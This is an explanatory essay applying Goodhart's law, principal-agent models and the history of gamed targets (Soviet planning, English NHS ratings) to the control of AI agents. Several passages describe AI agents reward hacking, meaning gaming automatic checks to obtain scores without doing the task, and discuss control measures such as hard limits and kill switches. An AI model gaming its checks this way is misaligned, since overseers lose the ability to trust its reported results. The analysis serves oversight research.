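# What failures of existing decision systems predict about control of AI agents

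## What is being compared, and when does an old failure predict a new one?

Legislatures delegate inspections to agencies, shareholders delegate the running of a business to managers, and investment funds delegate the timing of trades to programs. Companies now delegate work to AI agents as well. The older arrangements have often failed, sometimes at great expense, and investigators have documented many of the failures in detail. We can learn about AI agents from those records only if the causes of the older failures also operate in the new systems.

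### Overseers, agents and proxies

Each of these arrangements has an overseer (economists say "principal"), the person or body whose purposes the decisions should serve and who is responsible for correcting them. The overseer relies on an agent, which may be an official, a firm, an algorithm or an AI system. Agents usually have information the overseer lacks, and some have aims of their own. The value the overseer loses as a result is called the agency loss.

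An overseer can rarely observe the goal directly, so they watch a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, the manager of a shop's telephone help line wants customers' problems solved but cannot listen to every call, so she pays each clerk a bonus based on the number of calls they close per hour. At first this number is a fair guide, because good clerks close more calls. Then some clerks discover that cutting off difficult callers, or transferring them to another department, raises the number faster than helping them. Raising the proxy through actions that do not advance the goal is called gaming.

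The pattern is named after two scholars who described it in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wrote about the indicators governments use to judge schools and social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

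Goodhart's law describes the manager's loss of information, since she can no longer tell from the count which clerks are good. Campbell's law describes the harm to the help line itself, which gets worse because clerks now put their effort into moving callers along. Neither law gives the size of the effect. Working that out takes a formal model of how an agent divides its effort when the measure is distorted.

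### What an AI agent is, and what it could do in late 2026

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the software tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. "Plans" here means producing outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them, and doesn't imply understanding or intent. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also contain checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval. A coding assistant that edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that answers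 a question and stops is not.

In mid-2026, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly used agents in one of two settings. Inside the company, agents wrote code or did research that staff or software could check afterwards. In customer-facing work, firms limited agents to narrow, high-volume jobs such as processing documents. Few of the firms had deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business.

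The best-known gauge of what agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its unit is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks against the clock, the AI agent makes six runs at each, and the analysts fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*. Written out, the curve is

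P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets the steepness and *h* is the horizon, since at *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty. It does not say how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does it promise even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

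*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about 50 minutes. By May 2026 the test was running short of hard tasks, and when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that capabilities were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR's original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The November update added far longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

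The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could mean anything from about 4 hours to about 23. The same proportional increase in horizon can also reflect different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the growth since March 2025 has been above that range,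 which makes it more impressive.

The kinds of work the tasks leave out matter more for questions of control. METR's main suite consists of self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The horizon is therefore a proxy for usefulness in ordinary work. The November update also added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Still, within a year the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" on such tasks to "borderline above" it. Agents are strongest on tasks that can be checked automatically, but an automatic check is the sort of proxy that an agent can game.

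### Gaming, faulty rules and interaction failures

Gaming is only one way a decision system can fail, and people often use the word for other kinds of failure. One is a faulty rule, where the system follows its instructions but the instructions are wrong. Suppose the help line's script tells clerks to refuse a refund unless the order number has seven digits, and the shop switched to eight digits in the spring. Clerks who follow the script now refuse every recent customer a refund. Another is an interaction failure, where several systems each follow their own rules but cause harm by reacting to one another. Suppose the script sends callers with missing parcels to the courier, whose own script sends them back to the seller. Each script is reasonable by itself, but together they send the caller back and forth.

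One way to tell them apart is to imagine clerks who don't care about the bonus and only want to help. The gaming would stop, but the refund error would continue for as long as they followed the script. So would the circling between shop and courier, which neither firm would find by checking its own script for mistakes.

The distinction matters because the controls differ. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is a stronger condition than obedience. By this definition, the manager of a perfectly obedient help line lacks control if callers go unhelped. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each of the help line's failures damages a different part of that loop.

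Gaming distorts the sensing, because the manager judges the help line by the same number that clerks are paid to raise. She needs either a second measure that the clerks cannot influence, such as calling back a random sample of customers, or a weaker bonus. A faulty rule is a failure in the decision-making. Supervising the clerks more closely would make it worse, because they do the damage by following the rule. Calling customers back would eventually reveal the error, but testing the script on last week's orders before using it would reveal it sooner. When losses mount too fast for anyone to find the mistake, they can be contained by a hard limit, which is an automatic check that blocks an action and that neither the agent nor its operator can override. A kill switch, which immediately stops one agent or one firm's systems, can contain losses after the error has started to do harm.

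Interaction failures are hard to stop because each overseer can intervene only in their own part of the system. Reid and colleagues give a small example with AI agents. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on a plain-text request that mentions neither the departure airport nor the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys an executive's business-class ticket from the wrong city. Their remedy is to put a form with required fields between the agents, so that the booking agent stops and asks when a field is empty. In a market, the remedy may have to cover every participant. In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive US share prices down and back up within an hour. Regulators then extended the use of circuit breakers, which are rules that pause trading across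 a market or system when it crosses a set threshold.

Real incidents can involve more than one kind of failure, and training AI models makes the first two kinds harder to tell apart. A developer who writes a careless automatic test has written a faulty rule, and a model trained against that test may learn to game it. A workable way to separate the two is by who supplied the harmful action. The rule was faulty if the instructions specified that action, and the agent gamed the score if the instructions specified only a score and the agent arrived at the action itself.

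### When an analogy holds

Arguing from analogy means expecting a failure seen in one system to occur in another. Resemblance alone is a poor basis for this. A firm and an AI agent both pursue targets, but a thermostat does too, so that similarity is too broad to support a prediction. A sounder argument has three steps. The first is to name the mechanism that caused the old failure, in terms that make sense outside the old system. The second is to look for that mechanism in the new system, using evidence about the new system. The third is to check whether each difference between the two systems affects the mechanism. Even a striking difference does not weaken the prediction unless it does.

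Suppose the shop replaces its clerks with an AI agent and trains it to maximise the number of conversations closed. The old failure needed a pressure that favoured whatever raised the count, an action that raised the count without helping anyone, and a manager who saw little besides the count. All three are still present, and the pressure now comes from a kind of training that developers use routinely. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to training that rewards outputs that pass an automatic check. There is also direct evidence that such training can lead to gaming. Before publishing a time horizon, METR uses both software and people to search the runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent obtains the score without properly doing the task, and corrects the scores.

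The prediction holds even though an AI agent has no use for a bonus. The bonus mattered only because it made behaviour that raised the count more common, and training does that without money. The prediction would be weaker if the shop neither trained the agent on the count nor mentioned the count in its instructions. Even then, the pressure could return in another way, for instance if managers tried several versions of the agent and kept whichever closed the most conversations.

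Whether an old remedy will work on an AI agent has to be tested separately from whether the old failure will recur. A manager who caught a clerk hanging up on customers could threaten to dismiss him, which works because he wants to keep his job. An AI agent may repeat the clerk's failure without having any such wish, so the same threat may not restrain it.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, propose a more general mechanism that firms and learning machines share. Both maximise some quantity within constraints, and the best solution tends to lie on the edge of what the constraints allow. A theorem guarantees this for linear problems, where at least one corner of the permitted region attains the best value if one exists. LaCroix and Bengio offer a thought experiment for firms. If removing a law would let a profit-maximising company earn more, the company was already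 operating at the limit of that law. Large firms' lobbying against regulation suggests that this is common. When a company operates at the limit, a small drafting error in the law is enough to allow harm.

The argument is a good guide to where failures will concentrate, but a weaker guide to how a particular agent will behave. Some non-linear problems have their best solution well inside the limits, as LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge, and neither a company nor a trained model maximises anything exactly. Finding out how close an AI agent comes to the limits requires observing AI agents.

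### Which controls from human organisations carry over

Reid and colleagues apply similar reasoning to controls. Organisations have always had to coordinate imperfect people, and the report lists existing practices that organisations can extend to AI agents. These include least permission, which gives each role only the access it needs, and separation of duties, so that nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action. The list also includes audit trails and checks on suppliers and counterparties.

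Other assumptions also fail to hold for AI agents. Agents act at machine speed, so a failure can spread before a person can step in, and reviewers meant to handle occasional escalations receive more than they can read. A company may run many instances of one agent from a single specification, so one flaw appears in all of them and leads to correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at the same time. According to the report, this has no analogue among independently minded employees. An agent's identity is also transient, so there is no lasting individual to dismiss or hold personally liable. Messages between agents can also drift into forms that people cannot follow.

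The division comes from analysis, and the report does not estimate how much harm any of the practices would prevent. The division also looks less tidy when one considers why each practice works. Least permission seems the safest to carry over, because it removes the means to do harm whatever the agent's motives. Separation of duties depends on the second person being likely to notice the first person's mistakes. Two instances of the same model may share a blind spot, in which case one instance's approval of the other's work is worth much less than a colleague's signature. An audit trail is useful only to the extent that somebody can read it in time and understand the language it is written in.

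It also matters who can apply a control. Reid and colleagues point out that within one organisation, a single body can impose whatever it likes on every agent. When agents from several organisations interact, each organisation governs only its own and depends on shared rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no shared rules. This boundary is easy to cross by accident. For example, a customer who uses an AI agent to contact a company's help line has connected an agent that the company does not govern. For agents that a company does govern, they want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions and for the limits placed on it. That party can still be dismissed or held liable.

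## Why does rewarding a measure pull behaviour away from the goal?

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, by the management scholar Steven Kerr (1975, updated 1995), collects cases in which an organisation rewarded one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. In one case, a large American insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, while those who received too much usually kept quiet. Clerks often could not tell from the doctor's statement which of two operations the patient had had, and writing to ask would have hurt them on another measure, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

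Kerr suggests several causes for the gap between what managers reward and their stated goals. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards, and they pay too much attention to the parts of a job that are easy to see. They may also put fairness or another moral aim ahead of efficiency. Sometimes the gap is no accident, because managers are getting the behaviour they privately want, whatever they say in public.

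His evidence is anecdotal, and some of the anecdotes have other possible explanations. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent. Of 598 cases begun and completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Without figures from a county that paid the same fee for either verdict, we can't tell how many of those verdicts were due to the difference in fees. The anecdotes also don't show when rewarding a measure does more good than harm, a question better suited to a model.

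### When tasks compete for attention

In the standard economic model of pay, the agent had a single task, so the overseer only had to worry about how hard the agent worked. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers agents with several tasks, where pay also affects how they divide their attention. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

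Suppose the test measures basic skills perfectly and nothing measures the rest. If teachers do some of the unmeasured teaching without extra pay, the best bonus for test results is

bonus = *B*₁ − *kB*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more drilling, *B*₂ is the value of a little more of the other teaching, and *k* is the amount of other teaching that each extra unit of drilling displaces. Say an extra hour of drilling is worth 10 to the school but displaces half an hour of discussion, and discussion is worth 30 an hour. The formula gives 10 − 15 = −5. Teachers could easily lower scores to collect a negative bonus, so the school does best to pay nothing for scores, even though drilling is valuable and the test is accurate. If drilling made the other teaching easier, *k* would be negative and the best bonus would be larger than *B*₁.

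Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how careful it is, and careless work is worthless. The contractor is willing to work up to a point without any bonus. With a fixed fee, he doesn't mind how he divides that effort, so he will divide it as the homeowner asks. Even the smallest bonus for speed gives him a reason to put all his effort into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. The result is this extreme because, in the model, effort on the two tasks is perfectly interchangeable.

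Some real contracts fit the theory. Home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily, often do. Franchisees of McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, but managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the restaurant, so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might raise sales at the expense of that value. Other explanations are possible. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners may omit deadlines because they change their designs so often.

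Overseers can also protect unmeasured work without changing pay. They can forbid activities that compete with it, which matters most when they cannot measure the work they want. Or they can divide the jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks under a strong incentive and another does the remaining tasks under a weak one.

### What a distorted measure costs

Agents can neglect useful work or game the measure. The economist George Baker used a model that covers both problems. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) derives it for two tasks, and it extends easily to more.

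Let **a** be the list of the agent's efforts on each task. The value to the overseer is **f**·**a**, meaning that each effort is multiplied by its usefulness and the results are added up. The measure is **g**·**a**, where **g** lists how much each task raises the measure. Effort costs the agent *c*|**a**|²/2, so each extra unit on a task costs more than the last. The overseer pays a salary plus a bonus *b* for each unit of the measure. The agent works on each task until another unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives

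**a** = *b***g**/*c*

The overseer's goal, **f**, does not appear in this formula. Subtracting the cost of effort from the value produced gives the surplus that the two parties share:

surplus = *b*(**f**·**g**)/*c* − *b*²|**g**|²/(2*c*)

The salary only divides this surplus between them. The gain grows in proportion to the bonus, but the loss grows with the square of the bonus, so the surplus is largest at *b* = (**f**·**g**)/|**g**|² and falls back to zero at twice that value.

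The shop's help line example now has three tasks. Solving callers' problems is useful and raises the count of closed calls. Following up with customers afterwards is equally useful but doesn't affect the count. Cutting callers off raises the count but helps nobody. The tasks, in that order, have usefulness **f** = (1, 1, 0) and effect on the count **g** = (1, 0, 1). If the manager could direct all effort herself, the surplus would be 1 with *c* = 1 and 10 with *c* = 0.1.

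| Bonus | Efforts when *c* = 1 | Value produced | Cost of effort | Surplus, *c* = 1 | Surplus, *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 4 | −2 | −20 |

If the count measured value accurately, the ideal bonus would be 1, because that pays clerks exactly what a solved problem is worth. With this count, a bonus of 1 leaves no surplus. The best bonus is 1/2, which yields only a quarter of the attainable surplus because clerks still spend half their effort cutting callers off and none on following up. If each cut-off call did as much harm as a solved problem did good, **f**·**g** would be zero and any bonus would cause a net loss.

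The last column describes an agent that needs a tenth as much effort for every action. This greater capability makes the gains from a good arrangement and the losses from a bad one ten times larger, but the best bonus and the break-even bonus stay the same.

This changes if some tasks become easier relative to others. Suppose only cutting callers off becomes ten times easier. The bonus of 0.5, which used to be the best, now yields about −0.9. If only solving problems becomes ten times easier, the same bonus yields about 3.6. The size of future agency losses from AI is disputed, but it therefore depends partly on whether new capabilities reduce the effort of gaming faster than the effort of honest work.

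An AI agent has no distaste for effort, so applying the model to one means reinterpreting the model's terms. For an agent, *c* could stand for the computing time an action takes or for how hard the action is to discover during training, and *b* could stand for how strongly training favours a high score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the work of Holmstrom, Milgrom and Baker to AI and argues that the structure of the performance measure is uniquely transparent in AI systems. Developers can inspect the scoring program they wrote, while an employer often has to guess what staff will do to raise a number. Developers who know **g** still have to work out **f**.

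Baker also used the model to correct the common mistake of choosing a measure because it correlates with the goal. A closely correlated measure can still be a poor basis for pay, because past correlation can be a bad guide to which actions the measure encourages. For example, a division's earnings and its parent company's share price may move together for years because both rise and fall with the business cycle. A manager paid on earnings will still neglect long-term investments, which affect the share price but not this year's earnings.

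### Four ways a proxy can come apart from the goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that using a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

The regressional variant comes from noise. If a score is skill plus luck, the people with the highest scores are usually both skilled and lucky. When skill and luck vary equally and follow bell curves, someone who scores four points above average is, on average, only two points above average in skill. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes the regressional variant as apparently the easiest to deal with, since an overseer who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores. Discounting corrects the overseer's expectations, but some of the people chosen will still be the wrong ones.

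In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Among clerks who close between five and eight calls an hour, the faster ones may well be better, but a clerk who closes 40 is probably hanging up on people. *Embedded Agency* warns that this variant can appear suddenly as a system becomes more powerful, because the data that would reveal it lie outside the observed range.

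In the causal variant, the overseer's own intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who builds so many windmills in a windy place that the wind slows. The help line manager could make the same kind of mistake by limiting every call to five minutes after noticing that satisfied customers tend to have short calls. Those calls were short because the problems were easy, and the limit doesn't make hard problems easier.

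The adversarial variant involves someone with different goals. It covers gaming by an agent, Campbell's law, and what economists call the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that Goodhart's original law was not about the regressional variant. Both criticisms seem fair, because the adversarial category includes agents who use any of the other mechanisms, and the noise behind the regressional variant can mislead an overseer without changing anyone's behaviour. The list still helps an overseer choose remedies, since the extremal and causal variants can cause harm even when the agent is perfectly obedient. The remedy for those two is to test the proxy under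 new conditions before relying on it.

Pushing too hard on a proxy may merely waste effort or may make things worse, and none of the four variants settles which. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these outcomes the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between goal and measure is extremely large. If huge gaps are rare but not negligible (a "long tail" in statistics), optimising the measure can work against the goal. Roughly, the highest scores then tend to come from the largest errors in the measure.

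### Objectives that leave something out

Designers of AI systems face a version of this problem whenever they cannot list everything of value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The machine raises the value of its objective as high as the limits allow, or without end if there is no highest value.

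If this process settles down, every attribute omitted from the objective provably ends at its minimum. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can trade away a little of it for more of something in the objective. That outcome may be tolerable if the minimum is.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which pursuing any fixed objective that omits something will eventually push the person's satisfaction below any given level. The first is that, for any level of satisfaction, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that moving the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which can happen when each attribute has diminishing value. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition is also necessary, because without it the result does not hold for at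 least one incomplete objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A machine that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, total value first rises, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the designer chooses. The loss in this example is limited, and the unlimited losses in the theorem require an attribute that can fall much further.

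The theorem describes a machine that optimises a fixed objective indefinitely. Real systems may stop well before the damage begins, and the proof does not show how long the damage would take to begin. In Baker's model, too, moderate pressure on a proxy produces gains, but too much produces losses.

Changing the assumptions also suggests remedies. If the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any improvement in a suitable objective is a real improvement, but this is hard to arrange when there are many attributes and some are unknown. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective to include whichever attributes matter most at the time. That guarantees improvement as long as those attributes still matter more than the omitted ones, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to respond. If it might waste resources, the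 only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. The person must also remain able to change the objective or stop the machine.

### Contracts that cannot cover everything

Economists have long studied incomplete contracts, which don't specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains why developers cannot write a complete contract for a language model. They would need to define the right reward for every possible input and output, but there are too many situations to list, and nobody knows how to translate complex human values into a formula.

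*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a faulty reward function to an incomplete contract. People leave gaps in contracts because they make mistakes, drafting is expensive, courts cannot enforce some terms, and important information arrives later. Developers also make mistakes and learn things later. They also cannot engineer some of the rewards they would like to use into a working system, just as people cannot rely on contract terms that courts are unable to enforce.

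Since gaps are unavoidable, economists ask which incomplete contract works best. The parties can plan to renegotiate when they know more, as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model keeps revising the objective. Or they can let a third party, such as a judge, fill the gaps later. LaCroix and Bengio favour a similar approach to regulating companies, with broad principles that people interpret. They point out that the number of simple rules needed to reproduce what a deep neural network computes grows exponentially with the network's number of layers, and suggest that human moral judgement is just as hard to write down as rules.

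Employers often use their own judgement to reward what a measure misses. Gibbons describes Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for paying by the piece, where about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Courts cannot enforce a promise to reward good work fairly, so these arrangements last only while both sides value their reputations enough to keep their word.

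### When weak incentives win, and when a proxy is harmless

Strong incentives work well when the overseer can measure the goal itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works but can see how much gold the miner finds. Hard work raises the chance of a large find from one third to two thirds. The owner wants gold, so paying the miner $100 for a large find rewards the goal directly. The payment encourages hard work and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

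The models predict that weak incentives will work better than strong ones when valuable unmeasured work competes with measured work for agents' attention, especially if agents would do some of the unmeasured work anyway. They predict the same when gaming the measure takes little effort compared with honest work. An overseer can test this second prediction by strengthening the incentive in stages and checking the real goal separately. If Baker's model is right, results should improve at first and then get worse, even while the measure keeps rising. Developers can run the same test on an AI model by training it harder on a fixed score, and researchers have already measured gaming in such systems.

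A proxy is harmless when every action that raises it also serves the goal in about the right proportion. Gibbons cites a car windscreen company that began paying its workers for each windscreen they fitted. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted faster workers. The job was narrow and easy to monitor, so the workers had little else to neglect. In broader jobs, overseers can sometimes create similar conditions by checking quality separately. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms that use them often monitor quality carefully. A proxy's good record is reassuring only for the conditions that produced it, since a more capable agent may find ways to raise the count that no windscreen fitter found.

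## How did public agencies come to serve their measures?

The Soviet Union rewarded measured output across a whole economy, rather than in a single job as the windscreen company did. From the late 1920s, central planners gave state enterprises annual output targets, and directors who met them earned bonuses and kept their posts.

### Soviet targets and the ratchet

Soviet planners could not specify every size of nail or sheet of glass, so they added different products together in a common unit. Each unit encouraged its own kind of waste. Targets in tonnes led factories to make goods heavier than anyone needed, targets in roubles led them to use expensive materials, and targets in tonne-kilometres encouraged transport firms to carry heavy loads long distances. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained publicly that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because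 planners measured chandeliers in tonnes.

Fixing the prices used to add up output did not solve the problem. Planners used the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" from 1928 to 1950, and *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, by the economic historian Mark Harrison, treats them as an agency problem. A product invented in 1935 had no 1926 price, so officials had to assign one, and the factory gained if that price was high.

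Planners also tended to base next year's target on this year's output, a practice called the ratchet. Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year but made only 100 last year, and its director earns a bonus whenever output beats the previous year's. If the factory makes 120 units straight away, he earns only one bonus. If it raises output by 4 units a year, he earns a bonus five years running, but the country gets 40 fewer units over those years than if the factory had run at capacity. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, cite the economist Alec Nove's 1958 remark that a wise director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%.

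Soviet planners knew about these problems. A speech to the Communist Party's Central Committee, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *On Improving Industrial Management*, acknowledged that party officials, scientists and the press had been discussing the problems of industrial planning for years. The Soviet economist Liberman (1962) argued in the *Liberman Proposal* that detailed planning and bargaining over targets were stifling industry. He wanted planners to set only a few binding targets and tie bonuses to profit. In 1965 Premier Aleksei Kosygin proposed a sharp cut in the number of directives to factory managers, who, according to Time magazine, had learned to aim for the minimum that would satisfy officials in Moscow.

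Several things made the gaming hard to end. Planners depended on the factories for information about what they could produce, and a director who answered honestly got a harder target. According to Nove and the American economist Joseph Berliner, whose work Bevan and Hood draw on, the officials who supervised the factories overlooked the gaming or even encouraged it, because their own success depended on the same figures. Repairing one distortion also tended to worsen another. A planner could avoid the ratchet by giving every factory the same target, but then the best factories had no reason to exceed it. Liberman's remedy had a similar weakness, since profit is a good guide to value only if prices reflect value, and the state still set the prices.

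Bevan and Hood credit the Soviet system of output targets with industrialising a backward economy between the 1930s and the 1960s, and the system lasted about 60 years. Such targets may do the most good when an economy needs more of nearly everything, and less good once quality and variety matter. Planners saw that factories were gaming the targets, but seeing the gaming was not enough to stop it. They needed a source of information independent of the factories, run by people whose careers did not depend on what it reported.

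### English hospitals and ambulances

From 2001 the British government tried a milder version in England's National Health Service (NHS). It published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the local public body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. The rating used about 50 measures but depended most on a few key targets, mainly for waiting times. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs, while trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control.

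Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the number of people waiting more than nine months for a first planned admission fell from 185,000 in March 1998 to 41 in March 2005. The ambulance figures suggest that the sanctions mattered as well as the targets. England had aimed since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in the year to March 2000 only one of 17 trusts with comparable data met the target. In the year to March 2005, after the target had begun to count towards star ratings, 14 of them did. Wales had the same target without the star ratings, and the share of these emergencies it reached within eight minutes stayed at about 50%.

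Some of the improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer. Some trusts' records instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. The share of emergency calls that trusts counted as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

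Hospitals used other methods to meet their targets. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department, where the four-hour clock had not started. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. The worst documented harm was at an eye service in Bristol, which met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients are thought to have lost their sight over two years as a result.

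Investigators discovered most of this by comparing the official figures with sources the trusts did not control. Official data for 2004/05 showed that 96% of emergency patients passed through within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported doing so. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine cases were discovered only after outside pressure.

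Bevan, who had worked on the star ratings at the inspectorate until 2003, and Hood estimated that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed the measures, depending on the study. They could not be more precise because nobody audited the figures systematically, and they suspected that ministers preferred not to look. They proposed an independent auditor and less predictable assessments. However, the Audit Commission concluded from its final spot checks, at 55 trusts, that the errors did not undermine the national trends.

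### Did patients benefit?

The best evidence that waits really fell comes from a comparison with Scotland. The two countries had similar health policies until the UK government handed control to a Scottish administration in 1999, and Scotland did not adopt the English regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care*, compared the share of people on the waiting list who had waited longer than six, nine or twelve months, before and after England introduced its targets. Their estimate of the effect is

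effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

The subtraction removes any trend the two countries shared. The result would be misleading if their trends had already differed, but Propper and colleagues found no significant difference before 1999.

The share waiting more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England. By the more cautious estimates, the policy cut the share waiting over six months by about 20%, over nine months by about 35%, and over twelve months by about 60%. Health spending and staffing also rose in this period. Adjusting for either one made the estimates smaller, but they still showed a larger fall in England. The study cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the sanctions or the published ratings.

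Scotland's own waiting figures were a poor guide, even though its targets were mild. The published statistics left out some patients, including those who had deferred treatment or whose cases officials considered a low priority. In December 2002 almost 109,000 people were waiting, but the published statistics counted fewer than 79,000. Scotland met its twelve-month guarantee on the published figures but would have missed it under English counting rules.

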